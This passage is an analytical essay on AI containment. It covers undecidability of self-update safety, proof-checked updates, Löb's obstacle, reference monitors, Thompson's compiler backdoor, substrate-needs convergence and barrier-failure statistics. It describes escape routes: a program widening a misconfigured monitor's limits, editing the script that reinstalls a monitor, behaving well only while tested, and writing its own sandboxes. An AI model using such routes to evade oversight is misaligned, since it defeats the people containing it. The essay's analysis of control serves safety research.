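He concludes that even if we know a program is safe, no algorithm can decide whether its next version will be. His own example shows that this doesn't follow. In it, a program is safe if it finishes on every input, and Φ turns each program into one that never finishes on any input except possibly 0. The next version is therefore never safe, so an algorithm that always outputs "unsafe" is right about the next version of every safe program. No algorithm can decide whether the current version in this example is safe, but his conclusion assumes we already know that it is.

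If a system can update itself arbitrarily, the safety of its updates is undecidable, even when the current version is safe. Suppose "safe" means never writing to payroll, and the current version only prints the text of some program p. The next version takes that text, runs p with p's file commands switched off, and writes to payroll if p halts. The current version is safe whatever p is, but the next one is safe exactly when p never halts, and no algorithm can decide that for every p.

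A safety guarantee can survive even if a system's behaviour never stops changing. Suppose the assistant adds a new invoice layout every night for ever, and an update can only insert write commands that give the full name of an invoice file. We can prove by induction that every version leaves payroll alone. This conflicts with Gumbau Mezquita's conclusion from his theorem that an algorithm can certify that a system will stay safe only if the system's behaviour eventually stops changing, and that such a system is no longer general.

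He nearly concedes this later in the preprint, where he writes that Theorem 7 may not apply if Φ can make only a small, fixed set of changes, though this would reduce its capacity for self-improvement. How much it would do so depends on the system. A program also doesn't need to rewrite itself to be general, since an interpreter can run any program without changing its own text.

### Updates that come with a proof

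The company could let the assistant propose any update but install only those that come with a proof that the new version never writes to payroll, as in proof-carrying code. A fixed checker outside the assistant would check each proof. If the first version is safe and the checker is sound, every version that runs is safe, because it is either the first or one that passed the check. Nobody has to predict what the assistant will propose. If the assistant can't find a proof for an update, it keeps its current program.

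Gumbau Mezquita points out that checking an update takes time, and that a system that starts using the update before the check ends is running uncertified code. He treats waiting as a loss of availability, but the company can keep using the old version, which has already passed, while the checker examines the new one.

A gate of this kind will miss some good updates. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) studies gates that decide whether an update makes a system better. For any gate that always finishes, the paper uses the same construction as Pérez-Acle, a candidate program that runs the gate on itself and performs well only if the gate rejects it. The gate therefore either accepts a bad update or rejects a good one. Letting the gate toss coins doesn't help, even if it may err a third of the time, because a program without coin tosses could simulate every possible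 sequence of tosses and work out the more likely verdict.

Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this result is close to Rice's theorem. It doesn't threaten the company's checker, which only has to be sound.

They also show that a gate can be both reliable and complete if it limits how many candidates it considers and how long it runs each one. The guarantee then covers only the score the gate measures, and they construct a series of updates that each raise that score while the true score falls. Suppose the company handles 10,000 kinds of invoice and tests each update on 100 of them. If every update corrects one kind in the test and spoils ten outside it, then after 50 updates the test score has risen by 50, but the assistant gets 450 fewer kinds right overall. Proofs about payroll don't have this problem, because each one covers everything the new version could do.

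Many real gates estimate safety instead of proving it. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, calculates the effect of this over a long series of updates. Suppose a gate scores each update, and the scores of safe and unsafe updates follow bell curves with the same spread, but safe updates score one standard deviation higher on average. To accept only one in a million unsafe updates, the gate must set its threshold about 4.75 standard deviations above the unsafe average. Only about 87 in a million safe updates score that high. A sound gate that could prove half of the safe updates safe would accept 500,000 in a million, and no unsafe ones.

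Scrivens tried a simple proving gate on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. If the model has a safety margin m, and moving its parameters by a distance d changes its behaviour by at most L × d, then any move shorter than m/L is safe. The gate accepted 35.2% of the safe changes. The full experiment used an estimate of L, so the guarantee holds only if that estimate is right. The number of accepted changes is also a poor measure of progress, since a model that has to stay close to its starting point may go through many changes without getting much better.

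### Does every supervisor need a supervisor?

The company could instead use a second AI system to supervise the assistant, but then somebody has to check the second system. Gumbau Mezquita argues that this regress never ends. In his view, a supervisor weaker than the system it audits will miss some violations, so the supervisor has to be just as general. It will then modify itself too, and by Theorem 7 nobody can certify that it will remain reliable.

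This argument doesn't apply to a proof checker, which never has to modify itself. As with proof-carrying code, the checker can also be much weaker than the system it checks, because checking a proof is easier than finding one. Similarly, checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication, but finding those two factors takes some searching.

A checker that reads a program's text can cover infinitely many cases of its behaviour at once, as the ban on write commands does. Gumbau Mezquita argues against weak supervisors by assuming that a checker which finishes can examine only finitely many cases, so the program can misbehave in another. That is a good objection to testing, but not to checks of the program's text.

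So the regress can end at a small checking program that never changes. People still have to trust its code, its logic and the hardware it runs on, so it matters that the program is short enough to examine.

The regress is harder to escape when nobody can state the rule formally, such as the rule that a letter must not mislead the accountant. A supervisor checking that rule has to understand the letter, so it may need to be about as capable as the assistant. Gumbau Mezquita's argument is stronger against proposals to have AI systems judge each other's work in such cases, though the lack of a formal definition is a bigger problem there than undecidability.

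### Gödel machines

A fixed checker limits self-improvement in one respect, because the system can never replace it with a better one. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a machine that may rewrite any part of its software, including the part that searches for proofs. It starts with three things:

- a program for its ordinary work
- a utility function, which defines success as a number
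- axioms that describe its hardware, its own initial code, its rewards and what its designers know about its surroundings

A proof searcher runs alongside the ordinary program, looking for a rewrite and a proof that making the rewrite now would give higher expected utility than leaving the code as it is. When it finds both, the machine carries out the rewrite. Leaving the code alone means the search continues, so the comparison accounts for better rewrites the searcher might find later. For this reason, Schmidhuber calls the resulting changes globally optimal, given the axioms and the machine's resources.

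He acknowledges that the machine must ignore improvements whose value it can't prove. A bigger problem for a barrier is that the proofs are about utility. If the utility function counts invoices but leaves out salaries, the machine might prove that overwriting payroll is useful because it frees disk space. And if an axiom about the hardware is false, a valid proof can still lead to a bad rewrite.

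### Löb's theorem

A Gödel machine that replaces its proof searcher has to rely on proofs that the new searcher hasn't found yet. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied the resulting difficulty in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013) and named it the Löbian obstacle. The obstacle comes from a theorem the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

Let T be a formal system that can express ordinary arithmetic, and let φ be any statement in its language. Löb's theorem is:

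If T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", then T proves φ.

In other words, T can vouch for its own proofs of φ only if it can already prove φ. The argument goes like this:

1. Assume that T proves "if T proves φ, then φ".
2. Build a sentence S that T can show to be equivalent to "if T proves S, then φ". Sentences can refer to themselves for much the same reason that programs can.
3. Now reason inside T. Suppose T proves S. Then T also proves "if T proves S, then φ". Since T can verify its own proofs, it proves "T proves S" as well. Together these give a proof of φ.
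4. By the assumption in step 1, φ follows. So T has established "if T proves S, then φ", which is equivalent to S.
5. T has therefore proved S, and it can verify that proof. By S itself, φ follows, so T proves φ.

For example, let φ be "0 = 1". If T is consistent, it can't prove φ, so by Löb's theorem it can't prove "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" either. That conditional is equivalent to "T is consistent", so a consistent T can't prove its own consistency.

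Suppose the assistant acts only after proving in T that the action is safe, and it is considering handing over to a faster successor that follows the same rule and also uses T. From the successor's code, the assistant can prove that if the successor takes an action b, then T proves "b is safe". To approve the successor, it must also prove that if T proves "b is safe", then b is safe. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this only for actions that it can already prove safe. If T could prove it for every action, T could also prove that overwriting payroll is safe.

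So the assistant can't approve the successor on these grounds, even though both follow the same rule. It could if the successor used a weaker system that T can prove correct. But that successor would need an even weaker system for its own successor, and a finite series of such systems eventually runs out.

The obstacle applies only when approval depends on trusting every proof that the successor might find. The assistant could approve a successor for a simpler reason, such as the successor having no write command. The external checker also avoids the obstacle, because it accepts a statement only after checking an actual proof of it. People outside rely on the checker being sound, but the assistant doesn't have to prove this in T.

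*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) proposes a similar solution. The first agent lets the second think but not act, so the second becomes an assistant that finds proofs. For a machine that modifies itself, this could mean limiting which parts of its source code it may rewrite.

### Trust without proof

Other researchers have looked for kinds of reasoning that Löb's theorem doesn't apply to. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once agents can reason about sentences that refer to themselves, and presents two logics that avoid this. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) considers a system that estimates how plausible a statement is by weighing arguments for it. Löb's theorem doesn't seem to apply to such a system, so it might be able to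 trust itself, but according to the paper, nobody yet has a clear enough picture of how it would work.

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) builds on a remark by Stuart Armstrong that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. In the paper's sense, an agent trusts its later self if it wouldn't prefer to modify that later self when given the chance. The first theorem concerns an agent that chooses its whole policy at the outset, meaning its response to everything it might observe. If the agent's results depend only on its outward behaviour, any policy that includes self-modification has an equally good counterpart without it, so the agent has no reason to prefer modifying itself.

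Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because an agent that makes every choice at once never has to trust a later decision. Their next theorem covers an agent that decides separately in each situation. To prove it, they assume that the agent's choices never work against each other, an assumption they call "bold and unjustifiable". They present these results as sketches that are far from practical advice.

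Even a complete theory of this kind wouldn't provide a barrier, because an agent with no reason to change itself will keep any bad goals it has along with its good ones.

### A monitor that the program cannot change

None of this trust is necessary if the guarantee doesn't depend on the program. On the small machine with 1,000 cells, programs may write only to cells 100 to 199, and payroll is in cell 250. Suppose the program itself is stored in cells 100 to 199, where it can rewrite any of its own instructions at any time. The monitor's proof still works, because each step of the induction depends only on what the next instruction does, not on where it came from. Every version of the program would leave payroll unchanged, whatever function Φ is.

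This guarantee would no longer hold if the program could change the monitor. Suppose an engineer sets the lower limit to 90 by mistake, and the monitor stores its upper limit in cell 95. The program can write 299 to cell 95, which the monitor allows, and can now write to cell 250. In a real system the access may be less direct. For example, the assistant might be unable to edit the monitor but able to edit the script that reinstalls it after a restart.

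Some current self-improving systems can't modify every part of their own machinery. The *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) produces coding agents that modify their own code, and it tests new versions instead of proving that they are better. The system can't change the outer process that stores versions and picks which ones to modify next. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), later systems such as Hyperagents made the modification procedure itself editable, which improved their performance across several fields. If that procedure also enforces the safety rules, making it editable lets the system change its own monitor.

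A compromise is to let a system tighten its own restrictions but never relax them, as the self-improvement loop does in *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026). Under this rule, the program on the small machine could narrow its range from 100–199 to 120–180, and every write that was forbidden before would still be forbidden. The paper also describes an exhaustive automated check that no action bypasses the gate. The check covers a model of limited size, so a larger system could behave in ways that the model doesn't include.

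### Proofs about code that changes

The monitor's proof establishes very little about what the program does inside its range. Proofs that establish more usually assume that the program's code stays the same, but they don't have to. *Certified self-modifying code* (Shao, Cai and Vaynberg, 2007) presents a way to prove things about programs that alter their own instructions while running. The method treats instructions as data in memory, so a proof can describe changes to them in the same way as changes to any other data.

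For example, suppose cell 120 contains the instruction "add 1 to cell 130", and the program sometimes replaces it with "add 2 to cell 130" or changes it back. We can prove that cell 120 always contains one of these two instructions. So running cell 120 never makes the number in cell 130 smaller, even if we can't predict when the program will switch.

The method matters for ordinary software too. Just-in-time compilers, which many web browsers use, write new machine code while a program runs and then execute it. In *Verified Just-In-Time Compiler on x86*, Myreen proved such a compiler correct. The proof uses a model of the processor that includes its instruction cache, because a processor may keep using an old copy of an instruction after the program has overwritten it.

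In these cases the programmer knows in advance what kinds of code the program will write and can prove something about all of them. An AI system that invents new kinds of update would have to supply a new proof for each one.

### When the contained system helps to write the barrier

A system can also influence a monitor if the monitor's developers let the system write some of the code. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. This figure is self-reported and doesn't show how much of that code belongs to barriers around Claude. It also provides no evidence that Claude hid anything. But a model that writes most of its developer's code could well write parts of the sandboxes and tests used on its successors.

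*Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) showed how hard it can be to find sabotage in a compiler, the program that translates human-readable source code into the machine code a computer runs. Thompson altered a compiler for the C language in two ways. When it compiled the login program of the Unix operating system, it added a second password that he knew. When it compiled a new version of itself, it inserted both alterations into that version.

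Thompson then installed the altered compiler and deleted both alterations from its source code. Anyone who read the source of the compiler or the login program would have found nothing wrong, but each newly compiled version still contained the sabotage. He concluded that no amount of checking source code can protect people from code they don't trust.

A proof about machine code can catch a back door that a compiler inserts. The seL4 team proved that the kernel's machine code matches its C code, so such a back door would make the proof fail. However, the program that checks the proof was also compiled, and somebody has to trust the compiler that produced it.

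An annotated copy of Thompson's lecture mentions a countermeasure from a PhD dissertation. David Wheeler described it in 2009, and it uses a second, unrelated compiler:

1. Compile the suspect compiler's source code with the second compiler.
2. Use the result to compile the same source code again.
3. Compare the output, bit by bit, with the machine code of the suspect compiler.

If the suspect compiler is an accurate translation of its source, and compiling the same source always gives the same output, the two match. Thompson's alterations would show up as a difference, unless the second compiler contained them too. The company could use a compiler it archived before it had any AI system, since the assistant can't have tampered with that copy.

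This test only compares machine code with source code, so people still have to examine the source. The assistant could make that easier by writing a new monitor together with a proof that it is correct. But the company's engineers then have to write the specification themselves, or at least understand every line of it. If the specification leaves out the backup program that can overwrite any file, payroll will still be exposed, even if the monitor and the proof are flawless.

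## Must a barrier around a self-maintaining system fail in the end?

The company's engineers replace the disks and fans in the computer that runs its assistant. If they stopped, the assistant would eventually stop too. A self-maintaining system could repair, replace and reproduce its own physical parts without human help. No AI system can do this yet. To do so, a system would have to run mines, chemical plants and chip factories as well as computers.

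The philosopher Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen, who has tried to make Landry's reasoning accessible to AI safety researchers, argue that nobody could permanently keep the effects of such a system within safe limits. They call the process that would defeat every control "substrate-needs convergence", where "substrate" means the physical material that makes up a system. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, an introduction to the theory, concludes that the machinery would gradually make the Earth uninhabitable for biological life, that no design could prevent this even in principle, and that the only way to be safe is not to build it.

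### The argument in six steps

Ellen sets out a short version in *The convergent dynamic we missed*. Another summary, *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, which Ellen helped to edit, has a separate premise about how serious the failures of control must be. Together they give roughly this argument:

1. Physical parts wear out, so machinery that maintains itself must keep making new ones. The parts also change as the machinery learns new code and produces new hardware.
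2. Some parts happen to affect their surroundings in ways that help more parts like them to exist. Those parts become more common.
3. Machine parts need different conditions from human bodies, and the conditions that suit the machinery would kill people.
4. No control system built into the machinery can detect and correct all the effects its parts have on the world.
5. The uncorrected effects are serious enough to build up over time.
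6. So the machinery eventually changes the environment until humans can't survive in it.

Step 2 is natural selection, which works whether or not the machinery has any goal. Ellen contrasts it with instrumental convergence, the better-known idea that a system with almost any goal would seek resources to achieve it. Landry compares the machinery to animals that build nests without knowing why.

To illustrate step 3, Ellen points out that making silicon chips takes temperatures above 1,400 °C, hot enough to burn a human body. But existing factories keep that heat inside a furnace, where it doesn't burn anyone. Different needs lead to conflict only if the machinery's conditions spread to where people live. Ellen accepts that machinery could measure and control temperature and pressure, but argues that it would also need innumerable subtler conditions that no built-in method could keep in check.

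Ellen also reports Landry's estimate that selection among machine parts would destroy the world's ecosystems in less than 500 years. The reasons given are that machinery can reuse existing code, copy it exactly and produce new hardware in days to months. These are reasons to expect faster selection than in animals, but Ellen doesn't derive the 500-year figure from them.

### What Rice's theorem contributes

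In an interview on The Jim Rutt Show (*Transcript of EP 181*), Landry explains Rice's theorem using the example of a message from an alien civilisation. People would want to know whether the message was safe before reading it, since it might work like a computer virus. He says no algorithm can determine this for every possible message, and that for the same reason nobody can predict, even in principle, what an AI system will do.

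The alien message is a good example of an arbitrary program, because its readers have no influence over how the aliens wrote it. Engineers design their own machinery, so they could build it from proven parts, as *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* proposes. Supporters of Landry's view could reply that a system that learns turns into a program nobody chose. That may be true of the code it learns, but not necessarily of a monitor that the system can't change.

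Landry's argument relies on several limits, of which Rice's theorem is one example. He lists five things he thinks safety requires: knowing the system's inputs, modelling what happens inside it, predicting its outputs, comparing those outputs with a standard of safety, and constraining what it does. He argues that none of these can be done completely, in some cases for mathematical reasons and in others for physical ones such as quantum uncertainty. He also says that the whole effort fails if any one of them is missing.

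But the monitor on the small machine does only the last two, and payroll is still safe. Quantum uncertainty also makes little difference, because a locked steel door keeps people out even though no one can predict exactly where an electron will be.

So Rice's theorem supports only the part of step 4 about prediction. Step 1 rests on the physics of wear, step 2 on selection and step 3 on chemistry. Step 5 is a judgement about size, and none of the impossibility results Landry mentions establishes it.

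### Ashby's law of requisite variety

Step 4 also claims that the parts have too many effects for any built-in control system to correct. This resembles the law of requisite variety, which the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby published in 1956. Suppose a regulator faces D different disturbances and has R possible responses, and that under any single response, each disturbance would lead to a different outcome. Then the regulator can't reduce the number of possible outcomes below D/R.

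For example, a regulator with 10 responses to 60 disturbances must use at least one response for six or more of them. By assumption, those disturbances then lead to different outcomes. To keep the outcome the same, the regulator would need 60 responses. If a planet full of machinery can disturb the environment in more ways than its control system can respond to, some disturbances will get through.

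The law assumes that different disturbances lead to different outcomes when the response stays the same, which is false for a wall. Ashby himself described passive defences such as a tortoise's shell, which reduces many kinds of blow to almost nothing. The monitor likewise responds to every forbidden write by blocking it, so payroll stays the same whichever of infinitely many values the program tried to write.

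That helps the company because everything its assistant does to memory has to go through the monitor. It would help much less with machinery that shares air, water and soil with people, since no component could inspect every effect of a mine on a river. Landry and Ellen's argument is therefore strongest when the machinery already runs its own mines and factories, and much weaker against a barrier that stops a system from acquiring them. Making computer chips takes many suppliers, so people could stop a system from making its own by keeping control of one essential input, such as the machines that print circuits onto silicon, as long as the system can't make a substitute.

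### Can the machinery correct its own drift?

A commenter on Ellen's post objects that a capable AI could protect itself against selection. It could run many copies of its software that constantly compare themselves and switch off any that have changed. It could also attach a checksum to its code, a short number that is computed from the code and almost certainly changes if the code does.

The arithmetic supports the commenter on copying errors. A random error has about one chance in 10<sup>77</sup> of leaving a good 256-bit checksum unchanged. If the machinery made 10<sup>18</sup> faulty copies every second for ten billion years, the chance of even one going unnoticed would be less than one in 10<sup>41</sup>.

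Ellen replies that this works for simple errors such as flipped bits but not for more ambiguous ones, such as a neural network making things up or automated factories interacting harmfully. The reply is reasonable, because a checksum detects a change only when there is a correct original to compare with, and nobody has a correct original of a river next to a new mine. But the things the machinery most needs to preserve could include a rule about rivers, and a checksum can keep the text of that rule intact.

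Incomplete control can also stop a variant from spreading. Suppose one part in a million carries a variant that multiplies 1% faster than the rest in each generation. At one generation a month, the variant takes about 1,390 generations, or 116 years, to make up half of all parts. If inspections remove 2% of the carriers in each generation, the variant's growth relative to the rest becomes 1.01 × 0.98, or just under 0.99, so it dies out.

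Ellen replies that inspections remove only the variants they can detect, leaving the undetectable ones to spread. Bacteria become resistant to antibiotics similarly. But selection also requires that copies inherit the variant. A bacterium copies its own genes, including any mutations, whereas a factory can build every robot from one master design, so a robot with a useful defect doesn't pass it on. However, a learning system is valuable partly because it does pass on what it has learned. The amount of selection then depends on how much its learning can affect the way it makes its parts, and designers have some choice about that.

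Another objection is that existing chip factories have faults all the time, but people and automatic controls correct them before they accumulate enough to kill everybody nearby. Defenders of the argument answer that today's factories need living workers and a working human economy, so a factory that poisoned its workers would soon have trouble operating, while self-maintaining machinery would not. They are right that this check would disappear, and that is a good reason not to let machinery become independent of people. But it doesn't show that every replacement for the check would fail.

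The commenter also suggests that a well-meaning AI could put most of its infrastructure on other planets, move to a different kind of hardware, or shut itself down if it found no safe way to exist. Ellen considers this circular because it assumes the AI will stay well-meaning, which is impossible if the argument is right. On the change of hardware, Ellen says that a system built like living tissue would no longer be artificial, so the theory wouldn't apply to it. This narrows the theory to machinery made of standardised parts.

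In the discussion of *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, a critic argues that a system needs intelligence to create and maintain protections, so control should be easier for a superintelligence. The reply is that this rejects the fifth premise, about how serious the failures are, but not the earlier premises that some failures exist. That seems right. Nearly everybody can agree that no control system corrects everything, but whether what it leaves uncorrected builds up until it kills people depends on rates that nobody has measured, since the machinery doesn't exist.

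### The attempt at a mathematical proof

Landry has written out his reasoning in computer programs and carefully defined prose. *Formalize the hashiness model of AGI uncontainability*, a call for collaborators on a project that Ellen leads, says that other researchers can't readily check the reasoning in this form and that nobody had yet constructed a theorem in mathematical notation. The project aimed to produce one with the help of Anders Sandberg, one of the three researchers who analysed Oracle AI in 2012.

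Sandberg proposes a simplified model for studying when a control system can keep an AI's output within a desired set. Both the AI and the control system are functions that turn one string of bits into another. The functions vary in their complexity, measured by the size of the circuit needed to compute them, and in their "hashiness", meaning how thoroughly they mix information. A function that copies its input isn't hashy at all, because changing one input bit changes only one output bit. In a cryptographic hash function, changing one input bit changes about half of the output bits, in a pattern that nobody can predict without computing the function.

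A theorem along these lines seems possible. If an AI's effects on the world were as thoroughly mixed as the output of a hash function, a simpler control system would be very unlikely to work out which actions lead to harm. But the proof would need the further premise that real machinery affects human survival in this way, and many of its effects aren't like that. For example, doubling the poison in a river makes the water more dangerous to drink in a fairly predictable way. Engineers can also choose designs whose effects are easier to trace.

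The project's organizers hoped to draft at least one paper by an April deadline, but no finished proof appears to have been published. In their call for collaborators, they also ask applicants not to look for flaws until they understand the model, and admit that they can't offer good evidence in advance that the effort will be worthwhile. Explaining the model to Sandberg took eight hours of conversation. None of this shows that the argument is wrong, since unfamiliar ideas can be slow to explain, but other people have no good reason yet to treat it as a proof.

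### From "can fail" to "will fail"

Any physical barrier has some chance of failing each year, but whether it is certain to fail eventually depends on how that chance changes over time. A simpler argument for eventual failure, which doesn't rely on evolution, is therefore not valid in general, because it assumes that anything that can happen will happen given unlimited time.

Suppose a barrier has a 0.1% chance of failing in any given year, independently of the other years. Its chance of lasting 100 years is 0.999<sup>100</sup>, or about 90%, and its chance of lasting 1,000 years is about 37%. Over time, this chance approaches zero. If the company instead improves the barrier so that its chance of failing halves every year, the yearly chances add up to only 0.2%, and the barrier has about a 99.8% chance of lasting forever.

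More generally, let p<sub>n</sub> be the chance of failure in year n. If the failures are independent and each chance is less than 1, the probability that the barrier holds for ever is

(1 − p<sub>1</sub>)(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)(1 − p<sub>3</sub>)…

This product is greater than zero exactly when the sum p<sub>1</sub> + p<sub>2</sub> + p<sub>3</sub> + … is finite. Since 1 − p is never more than e<sup>−p</sup>, the product is at most e raised to minus the sum. If the sum grows without limit, the product shrinks to zero. If the sum is finite, the chances of failure from some year onwards add up to less than one half, so the probability of any failure in those years is also less than one half. The barrier also has some chance of surviving the finitely many years before then.

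If the years aren't independent, the same calculation works with each year's chance of failure given that the barrier has held so far.

A falling chance of failure isn't always enough to keep a barrier from failing eventually. In the middle row of this table, the chance is 0.1% in the first year, half of that in the second, a third of it in the third, and so on.

| Chance of failure in year n | Holds for 100 years | Holds for 1,000 years | Holds for ever |
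|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90.5% | 36.8% | 0 |
| 0.1% divided by n | 99.5% | 99.3% | 0 |
| 0.1%, halving every year | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.8% |

The barrier in the middle row is certain to fail eventually, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. But it has about a 98% chance of lasting a billion years, and its chance of still being intact doesn't fall below one half for more than 10<sup>300</sup> years. So even a valid proof that a barrier must fail in the end could be of no practical interest, unless it also showed how soon.

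In the physical world, the barrier's yearly chance of failure probably can't keep falling towards zero. An asteroid could hit the building, or several rare hardware faults could coincide, and no improvement to the barrier removes every such risk. If the yearly chance never drops below some fixed level above zero, however small, the chances add up to infinity and the barrier will fail if people need it for long enough. In this sense Landry and Ellen's conclusion about the very long run is probably right, but it applies equally to other physical barriers, such as bank vaults.

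For people deciding whether to build a system, how long the barrier has to last matters more than whether it would eventually fail. If a company runs an AI assistant for 20 years behind a barrier with a 0.1% yearly chance of failure, and then destroys the assistant, the barrier has a 98% chance of lasting that long. The number of barriers matters too. If 1,000 companies each rely on an independent barrier with the same yearly chance of failure, the chance that at least one fails within a year is 63%. If a single escape would be catastrophic, the risk calculation has to include every barrier in the world.

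The yearly chance that the barrier fails could rise or fall over time. The system could get better at finding weaknesses, and the barrier will wear out, but its keepers can also learn and make repairs. We can't calculate which way the chance will move without knowing how quickly each of these happens.

### How much testing would it take?

To find those rates, the company could run many copies of its barrier and count the failures. Suppose it observes none. It can be 95% confident that the yearly chance of failure is below p if a barrier with a chance of p or more would have survived the whole test no more than 5% of the time. For p = 1 in 10,000, the number of barrier-years, n, must satisfy

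(1 − 0.0001)<sup>n</sup> ≤ 0.05

which gives n of about 30,000. The company could test 1,000 barriers for 30 years each. As a rule of thumb, the number of failure-free years has to be about three times 1/p. And even a barrier that fails with a chance of exactly 1 in 10,000 a year has nearly a 10% chance of failing within 1,000 years.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini studied this problem in 1993, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They considered software such as an airliner's flight controls, for which regulators wanted less than one catastrophic failure in 10<sup>9</sup> hours, or about 114,000 years. No manufacturer could test for long enough to confirm that.

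They also considered someone who begins with no useful evidence about how reliable a system is. After watching it run for t hours without failing, that person should believe that it has a chance of

t / (t + s)

of running for another s hours without failing. A system that has worked for ten years therefore has only an even chance of working for another ten, as far as this evidence goes. To be much more confident than that, somebody needs strong evidence from another source, and Littlewood and Strigini doubted that the available sources were strong enough for the levels of reliability that people were asking for. A formal proof could be such a source, if its assumptions are likely enough to be true.

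These calculations assume that the tests resemble real use, so a system trying to get out undermines them. If it can tell that it's being tested, it can leave a weakness alone until the test is over. The company's 30,000 barrier-years of testing would then show only how the barrier copes with a system that isn't attacking it. Even if the system tried its hardest to break out during the tests, the results would apply only to that version. A more capable successor would need new tests, and a self-maintaining system might change several times before the company had finished the first set.

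Testing a barrier around a real self-maintaining system is also hard to justify in practice if a single escape would be irreversible, because the first failure would end the experiment and destroy everything the barrier was meant to protect. The company could test the barrier around weaker systems instead, but it would have to argue that the results apply to the real one.

### Layers that fail together

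Engineers usually reach low failure rates by combining several barriers. If three layers each have a 1% chance of failing in a year, independently of one another, the chance that all three fail in the same year is 0.01<sup>3</sup>, or one in a million. Showing a 1% rate would take about 300 barrier-years of testing for each layer, compared with 3 million for testing the whole arrangement.

The multiplication is valid only if the layers are independent. Suppose all three run on the same operating system kernel, and each year there is a 0.1% chance that somebody finds a kernel flaw that defeats them all. Each layer can still have a 1% chance of failing overall, so testing each layer separately wouldn't reveal the problem. But the chance that all three fail together is slightly over 0.1%, about 1,000 times higher than the multiplication gives. Adding a fourth layer on the same kernel would hardly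 reduce that chance.

The layers of a barrier can share a weakness that lies outside their code. For example, one wrong assumption about a network connection can defeat every layer that relies on it. In 2026, Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations let its models breach real organisations.

Layers can fail together even when they have no component in common, because some attacks are harder to stop than others. Suppose that 98% of attacks never get past either of two layers, and the other 2% have an independent 50% chance of getting past each. Each layer then stops 99% of attacks, and 2% × 50% × 50% = 0.5% of attacks get past both. That is 50 times the 0.01% found by multiplying the layers' overall failure rates, because an attack that has got past one layer is more likely to be one of the harder ones.

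John Knight and Nancy Leveson found this pattern in an experiment they published in 1986. Students at two universities independently wrote 27 programs to the same specification, and Knight and Leveson ran each one on a million test cases. Several programs failed on the same case much more often than if their failures had been independent. People working separately tend to make mistakes in the same difficult parts of a problem.

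An AI system looking for a way out would raise the share of clever attacks well above 2%, and it could learn from each layer it got past. The best defence is to make the layers as different as possible, such as a verified kernel, a network with no outside connection and a person who holds the only key to the room. This is harder if a self-maintaining system also maintains its own barrier, because every layer would then include parts supplied by the system it is supposed to contain.
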